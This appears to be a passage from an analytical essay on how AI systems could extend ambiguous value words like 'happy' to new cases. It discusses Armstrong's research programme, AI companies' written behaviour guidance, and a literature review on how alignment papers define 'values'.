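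He breaks the task into three steps that he thinks people carry out partly by instinct. They recognise that a situation is unusual in a way that matters, find the concepts missing from their first description of it, and then weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. The first step would be useful on its own, because a system that recognised an unfamiliar case could stop and ask for help. In the violinist's case, the system would have to detect that the drug separates two things that usually go together. It would then have to ask what the clinic's two numbers leave out, such as whether her low spirits amount to depression and whether she could stop taking the drug.

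Armstrong thinks language models are already good at the weighing but bad at choosing what to weigh. In an ancient story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in different words, with Diogenes gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model recognised the similarity to the old story but insisted that the fellow was human. It recommended that Diogenes use a chicken instead, without considering that the fellow might be one.

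One reader objected that this test was unfair because people watching Diogenes would see the chicken, whereas the model received only a few misleading words. The reader argued that a system that could describe the scene properly would solve the problem. Armstrong accepted that this would fix the example but thought that scene descriptions would fail elsewhere. He pointed to self-driving cars, which he said still need human supervision because they can't cope reliably with new situations. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, since driverless taxis already carry passengers, though remote staff can advise them. He is more convincing when he says that each side can interpret the record of failures and repairs as support for its own view.

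The same reader asked how anyone could verify that a system's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that, with a good theory of generalisation, researchers could test and partly prove that the system extended human values at least as well as any person would. This standard is clear when people agree, but much less clear for the violinist, because two thoughtful people may extend "happy" in opposite directions without either reasoning badly. A system could match one of them perfectly and still fail by the other's standard. Armstrong's method could detect that her case needs a value judgement and present it well to a human, but it needs a further principle to make the judgement itself.

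Another objection came from a reader, who warned that the research could be dangerous because a system may get better at handling new situations in general without getting better at extending human values. Armstrong agreed, and said that this was the problem he was trying to solve. He also admits that it is probably impossible to teach a system to generalise only values, so his work would make AI systems more capable too. He would rather take this risk early, with weaker systems, because he believes that others will build powerful systems anyway and that none can be safe without the ability to generalise values. This argument assumes that other methods, such as larger models and continued human correction, won't be enough. Outsiders will find it hard to judge, because he declined to give all the details when someone asked what the research would involve.

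### Value words in written guidance

AI companies now write down much of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. The company hopes that ordinary moral talk refers to something definite, but it accepts that the truth may be more complicated and doesn't try to resolve the matter. Where the constitution needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the company's explanations and its views on particular cases.

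This leaves the dispute between realists and subjectivists open, which seems wise for a company that can't settle it. It works well as long as ordinary usage favors one sense of a word. When a word has several ordinary senses, this approach has much the same drawbacks as leaving the word to context. Looking for the most coherent reading may not identify the intended sense either, if every example in the document fits them all. Anthropic does ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, which rules out some readings, but the violinist's career and her daily mood could both be part of her long-term flourishing.

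OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to look beyond the literal wording of an instruction to its purpose and context, and to ask for clarification when a wrong guess would be worse than stopping to ask. This combines two of the clinic's options, and it works well when the person giving the instruction knows what she wants. It helps less when she never noticed that the word had two senses.

Written principles can also shape a model during training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model uses a written principle to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices help train the reward model. If the principle is "choose the response that will make the user happier", whichever sense of "happier" the first model applies will affect the reward model's scores. There may be no human labellers whose disagreement could reveal the ambiguity.

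Researchers have rarely said what they mean by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited any of four influential works on training models with human feedback. They gave priority to the most cited and kept 94 that treated the alignment of AI with human values as a central concern. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described "values", yet 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used people's preferences as a substitute for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not identify any particular group of people whose values they meant.

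The emphasis on preferences partly results from how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. All four works they started from concern learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. Starting from other work, such as research on machine ethics, might have turned up more papers about principles. The sample also stops in 2024, before the latest written constitutions.

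A missing definition isn't always a fault. People can use the word "bird" without being able to define it, and a paper that only improves a training method may not need to say what values are. One paper in the sample describes its approach as working for any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. But mixed labels often don't reveal which outlook people had in mind. The company that trained one early model was more careful, saying it had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

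Smart and colleagues argue that using preferences commits researchers to a theory of value even if they do not state one. If a system maximises a single score, every value has to fit on one scale, and enough of one value can make up for the loss of another. This is the clinic's second option, with weights that nobody chose openly. Their criticism is fair for most methods that produce one score, but a model that predicts a range of scores or keeps rival interpretations separate does not have to make this assumption.

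The review also gives an unplanned example of how hard it is to apply a written question about values. At least two of five researchers read each paper and answered questions such as "Does the paper define or describe value?" They agreed on that question 75% of the time, but Smart and colleagues report an average agreement score of only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score can be this low because much of the agreement could happen by chance. For example, if two readers each answered "no" for a random 80% of papers, they would agree 68% of the time. Agreement of 75% would then cover only 7 of the remaining 32 percentage points, or about 0.22.

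Smart and colleagues describe their readers' agreement as about 85% overall, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70%. Readers agreed most often about whether a paper treated values as measurable (89%) and much less often about whether it recognised one basic value or several (54%). Smart and colleagues point out that their readers aren't interchangeable and may have had different standards for what counted as an answer. These differences make the 79% figure less certain and show how much readers can disagree over the word "value", even after writing the questions together and discussing many of their disagreements.
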